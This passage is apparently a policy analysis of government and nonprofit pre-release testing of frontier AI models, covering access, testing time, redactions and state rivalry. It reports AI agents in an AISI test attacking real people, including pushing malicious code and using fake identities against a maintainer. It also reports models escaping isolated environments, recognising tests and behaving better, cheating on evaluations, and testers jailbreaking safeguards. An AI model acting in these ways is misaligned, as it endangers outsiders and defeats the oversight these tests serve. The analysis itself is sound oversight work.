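The government has promised an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help too, by supporting Inspect as a common standard. If AISI also helped set requirements for testers of critical infrastructure, the UK Accreditation Service could certify companies that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that British companies would have an advantage because they could hire people who already know Inspect and work with the team that improves it.

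That advantage is probably small, since an American or Indian company can download the same software and train its own staff. AISI would also have a conflict of interest if it helped British companies grow while advising on the rules they must meet, because strict rules might exclude the companies it was supporting. The government could reduce this conflict by making another part of DSIT responsible for business support.

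Certificates could help exports more than the software does, but only if foreign customers or regulators accept them. A German hospital has little reason to pay extra for a British certificate that doesn't help it comply with EU law.

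## Tests before particular releases: stricter or weaker over time

A foreign government or customer can rely on a British or American test only if the test was strict. Between late 2024 and late 2026, outside testers got deeper access to frontier models, but it is not clear that they got more time to test them. The public often cannot find out how they tested a model or what the developer changed afterwards.

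### Seven releases

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. When given biology software, Claude matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio risks and broken guardrails*. In most cases, the testers got past its safeguards with jailbreaks that anyone could find online. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The institutes published a joint report on each model, four weeks after Claude's release and about two weeks after o1's.

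The models of 2026 were far more capable. Claude Mythos Preview, from April, was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The private evaluator METR gave it an unpublished machine learning problem with five key insights to find. Mythos Preview found four and Claude Opus 4.6 found two, according to *METR*, an online summary of these tests. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test the same four. But Mythos Preview was poor at judging which ideas were good, and it drew overconfident conclusions.

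Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. METR was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

The first table compares how outsiders tested seven releases.

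| Release | Known outside testers | Time with the model | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | UK and US institutes | Unknown | Before release; depth unknown |
| o1, December 2024 | UK and US institutes | Unknown | Before release; depth unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Before release; depth unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI, METR, Epoch AI | Unknown | METR had a pre-release version; AISI's depth of access unknown |
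| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Queries with visible reasoning, company test scores, a questionnaire and an interview |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR, AISI | Unknown | METR had queries, a questionnaire and an interview; AISI's access unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | AISI | Unknown | Unknown, including whether AISI had it before release |

The second table gives the results. A system card is the technical report a developer publishes with a model.

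| Release | A main finding | Change after the tests | Where the public could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Public jailbreaks usually worked | Unknown | The institutes' joint report |
| o1 | Better at hacking than earlier models | Unknown | The institutes' joint report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Often noticed that it was in a test | Unknown | System card; AISI two months later |
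| Claude Mythos Preview | First to complete both AISI ranges | Anthropic kept it off general sale; the part outside tests played is unknown | System card; AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | AI's effect on research in line with the existing trend | Unknown | System card; METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Well ahead of Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks | Unknown | System card; METR |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Beat AISI's hardest cyber range | Unknown | Press reports of AISI's result |

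CAISI does not appear in the first table after 2024. It probably tested some of the later models under its agreements with both companies. But it has not published a report on any of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the American government's tests have become stricter.

AISI's access to Anthropic's models is slightly clearer. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on AISI's tests in the system card for the November models. Anthropic published the card with the models, so AISI almost certainly had a version of them before release. This is the best public sign that the access Washington restored in October extends to Anthropic, which had not given AISI Mythos 5.1.

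### Deeper access, but little extra time

METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, about twice as long as AISI and Apollo Research had with Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier. But METR (2026) ran only a few tests in that time and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

A week of testing also reveals less than it did in 2024, because newer models keep improving as testers give them more computing power per task. AISI warned in July that developers and policymakers could underestimate models if they relied on low-budget tests, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A tester who kept the same budget and number of days could therefore run a weaker test each year.

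Good tests also become obsolete quickly. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had completed the hardest cyber range AISI had built. Once a model completes a range, the range can no longer measure what more the model could do. AISI then has to build a harder one, which takes staff away from testing.

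Access has improved more clearly. By September 2025, Anthropic was giving government testers models at several stages of development, versions that the public never saw, and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company changed its defences partly because of what the testers found. In 2024, testers could defeat Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks from the internet. The UK government reported that by late 2025 AISI's experts needed longer to find a universal jailbreak than they had for earlier models, though they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. The testing probably contributed to this improvement, although developers were also working on their own safeguards.

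METR recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. That left Anthropic plenty of time to respond, but METR had tested an early version, and Anthropic could have changed the model in those seven weeks. A strict system would test early, when testers have more influence on the product, and again late, when they know more about what customers will get.

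METR has also criticised Anthropic publicly and kept its access. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still let METR test its next models, and by August METR staff were working inside the company. A government institute would risk more by criticising a company, because the dispute could spread to the company's government.

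The weakest part of pre-release testing is still what follows from the results. Developers set their own thresholds for extra precautions and decide when a model has crossed them. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on system cards, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next threshold for biological risk, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have reached it. In one of Anthropic's trials, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished a task on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) within 16 hours without the model. A reader cannot tell whether Anthropic would have decided differently if 15 or 16 had said so.

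### AISI's July incident

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models to compare a new cyber range with an older one. It gave the agents access to the open internet, which a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August.

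In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases only the vigilance of the people involved had prevented harm.

Nine of the ten runs were among Mythos 5's 43 attempts, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The runs affected one another, because one agent had left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The results therefore don't show that Mythos 5 does this about 21% of the time.

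AISI was partly at fault. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable by permitted means, and AISI hadn't told the agents what they must not do online. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI had no system for watching these tests as they ran, so it relied on general security monitoring. Its security staff noticed strange traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour.

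The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt meant to make the developers' new tools look powerful. That is hard to believe of AISI, because it sells no models and had to admit that it had been too slow to reconsider a risky practice.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, it then tightened limits on internet access, added live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and reviewed how it designs tests and their environments. AISI could resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause covered most of September, so AISI could not have run its highest-risk cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 that month even if Anthropic had supplied the model.

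These changes make the tests safer but less realistic. A criminal's agent can download any tool and look up any target, while an agent in AISI's tests now has to work within limits. If it fails, the testers need to know whether the model lacked the skill or the network rules stopped it. AISI wants to keep as much realism as it can, but scores from before and after October may not be comparable. AISI could estimate how much the new rules affect scores by running an older, weaker model under both sets of rules.

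In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident that summer, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one got onto the internet on their own from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate, according to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*. AISI, by contrast, had given its agents internet access, so they did not break out of their isolated environment, but it misjudged what they would do with that access.

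OpenAI then built offline environments for training and testing, and used its strongest models to attack the barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had tried to keep separate. An institute with a tenth of OpenAI's computing power would struggle to check its own barriers as thoroughly.

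In the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" because, it said, the recent incidents had made it less certain. The accidents during these tests led to a more visible change than most of the planned results did.

### When a model recognises the test

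Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction $t$ of real situations, recognises a fraction $r$ of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Testers will then measure a rate of

$$m = (1 - r)\,t$$

If a model would misbehave 10% of the time in real use, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those, testers will see it misbehave in only 2% of tests. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

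Models can also infer a lot about who is testing them. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform and taken steps to hide the institute's identity. The agent still named AISI, identified one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that inferred this much in a real test could guess what the testers wanted to see.

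Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. After the July incident, AISI could not be sure when the agents understood that their actions were real and when they thought they were in a fictional exercise. An agent that thinks people are fictional may do things to them that it would refuse to do to real people. The mistake is still dangerous, because real people received the agents' messages.

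AISI has used the incident to design a new test. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Simulation lets testers study this behaviour without putting strangers at risk, but a model might detect the simulation and behave better than it would in real use. The October limits on internet access could make detection more likely, because a restricted network probably looks less like the real world.

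Testers sometimes get to read a model's reasoning, as METR did with Mythos 5.1. This helps when the model writes that it suspects a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that the company's models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

AISI found cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations in July 2026. A model that finds the answer by a forbidden shortcut gets a high score without showing the skill the test was meant to measure, so testers have to read the attempts as well as count the successes. This reading takes longer as the tasks get longer, which is another reason testers can do less in a fixed number of days than they used to.

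### Deep access and security

The access that makes a test strict can also help a thief or a spy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI report based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, offers a way to match precautions to the danger. Its "Access–Risk Matrix" rates how severe each of seven risks is for each of six types of access, which range from sending a model questions to handling its internals, training data or computing systems.

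The seven risks are, in plain terms:

- **Model theft:** someone steals the model.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone uses the access to build a model with similar abilities.
- **Model manipulation:** someone tampers with the model.
- **Safety bypass:** someone learns how to get past the safeguards.
- **Accidental exposure:** secret information leaks by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker gets hold of a tester's login.
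- **Access persistence:** a tester can still get in after the work is over.

With seven risks and six types of access, a developer has 42 combinations to consider. If a tester only needs to ask a model questions about chemistry, the developer should worry about a stolen login or a new jailbreak, but it doesn't need to give the tester access to the model's weights. If the tester wants to study the model's internals, theft becomes a much greater concern, and the developer might insist that the work happen on its own computers. Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual precautions, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each one.

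This is more useful than a general argument about openness, because a developer that refuses access would have to name the risk and explain why no precaution is good enough. Google supported the work, and a developer might see more danger in giving access than in refusing it. But the experts included evaluators and researchers as well as company staff, and Hurel and colleagues treat outside testing as essential.

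The matrix covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators, so the EU's AI Office could not adopt its ratings without adjusting them. A government institute may have secure buildings and cleared staff that a small nonprofit lacks, but it may also attract more attention from foreign spies. None of the seven risks directly covers what happened at AISI in July, when the model under test endangered outsiders. RUSI held its workshops in late 2025, before that incident, and a future version of the matrix could add harm to outsiders as an eighth risk.

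The AI Security Institute wrote in October that risks were now emerging earlier, during AI development. A model that employees already use inside a company can cause trouble before it is released, and testers who wait for the finished product will miss it. To test for this, outsiders would need deep access for months, which would make the security problem harder and give them far more information that the company wants to keep secret.

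### Who controls publication?

The two institutes wrote the 2024 joint reports themselves. For the newer Claude models, METR drafted its summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR worked under an unpaid agreement but still depended on Anthropic for access to the model and the company's data.

Such limits do not always matter much. METR removed some details from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what was missing and wrote that none of it had affected the conclusions.

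The limits mattered more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks from August, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

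Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's smaller October review or redact any part of it, but did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). For that review, METR had read only Anthropic's internal risk report. METR saw far more for the November assessment but could publish a smaller share of the evidence that mattered. A company can therefore give testers deeper access without letting the public check much more.

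Anthropic's reason for the redaction is serious. If the evidence described how the company speeds up its research, rivals could copy its methods, and a faster race might leave everyone less time for safety. But companies also have commercial reasons to keep such information secret, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redaction served safety.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher overall effect plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. But a reader of the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

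METR checked the report's conclusions as well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement only because METR had been allowed to read the private version of the report and say what it thought.

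A government institute could do the same job with more authority. AISI or CAISI could read the full evidence under secrecy rules and state publicly whether it supported the company's conclusions. That would protect the trade secrets, but other countries would have to trust the institute, and its government would know much more than they did about how fast AI was advancing.

### How rivalry affects the tests

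Rivalry between states can bring testers more money. The clearest case is CAISI, which has published a series of reports on Chinese models but no equivalent series on American ones. Rivalry with China has therefore made American testing of Chinese models more thorough and more public, with no visible benefit to people who want to know about American models. AISI's growing budget is weaker evidence, because Britain had good reason to spend more as models became more dangerous, whatever other states were doing.

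Testers can also check one another. The American and British institutes did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and again for Kimi K3. After the July incident, AISI said it intended to have METR do an independent review, and METR has investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. These checks are valuable, but most come from cooperation between allies or from a nonprofit. A Chinese institute that wanted to check American results could normally test only the public versions of Claude and GPT, with their safeguards on.

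Developers want credible results because customers and officials may not believe a company's own tests. This helps explain why Anthropic gave METR access after the criticism in May. The pressure to get credible results comes mainly from competition between companies, and could exist even if states were not rivals.

Rivalry could weaken tests if institutes softened their findings for fear of losing access, or if developers could choose the most lenient tester. In September 2026, AISI published an unflattering result on GPT-6 Astra four days after news that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models. This is evidence against the first worry, because an institute afraid of losing access would probably have waited. But it is only one case, and outsiders can't tell how many findings an institute chooses not to publish.

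The evidence that rivalry increases secrecy is stronger. Governments have good reason to hide a test that would show an enemy how to build a weapon, and companies want to hide their methods from competitors. Anthropic gave concern about competitors as its reason for redacting METR's work. CAISI has given no comparable public explanation for its silence on American models. Its mandate to strengthen America's position against China may be part of the reason, since a report on a flaw in GPT or Claude could help a Chinese competitor.

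American tests have also narrowed towards national security. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in 2026 covered only hacking, and the White House's threshold for a "covered frontier model" depends on cyber ability alone. AISI has kept a broader programme. Institutes that test for fewer dangers may examine each one more deeply, but they can miss risks they no longer test for.

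Pressure for quick releases shortens testing. It probably did so for Sonnet 4.5 and, according to the MP Charlie Maynard, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The companies were probably competing with one another more than trying to help their countries win. But a government that sees AI as a race with China has less reason to ask its own companies to wait. The voluntary American review window lasts at most 30 days, which is enough time for expert testing but not for a slow study of how much a model helps real people do harm.
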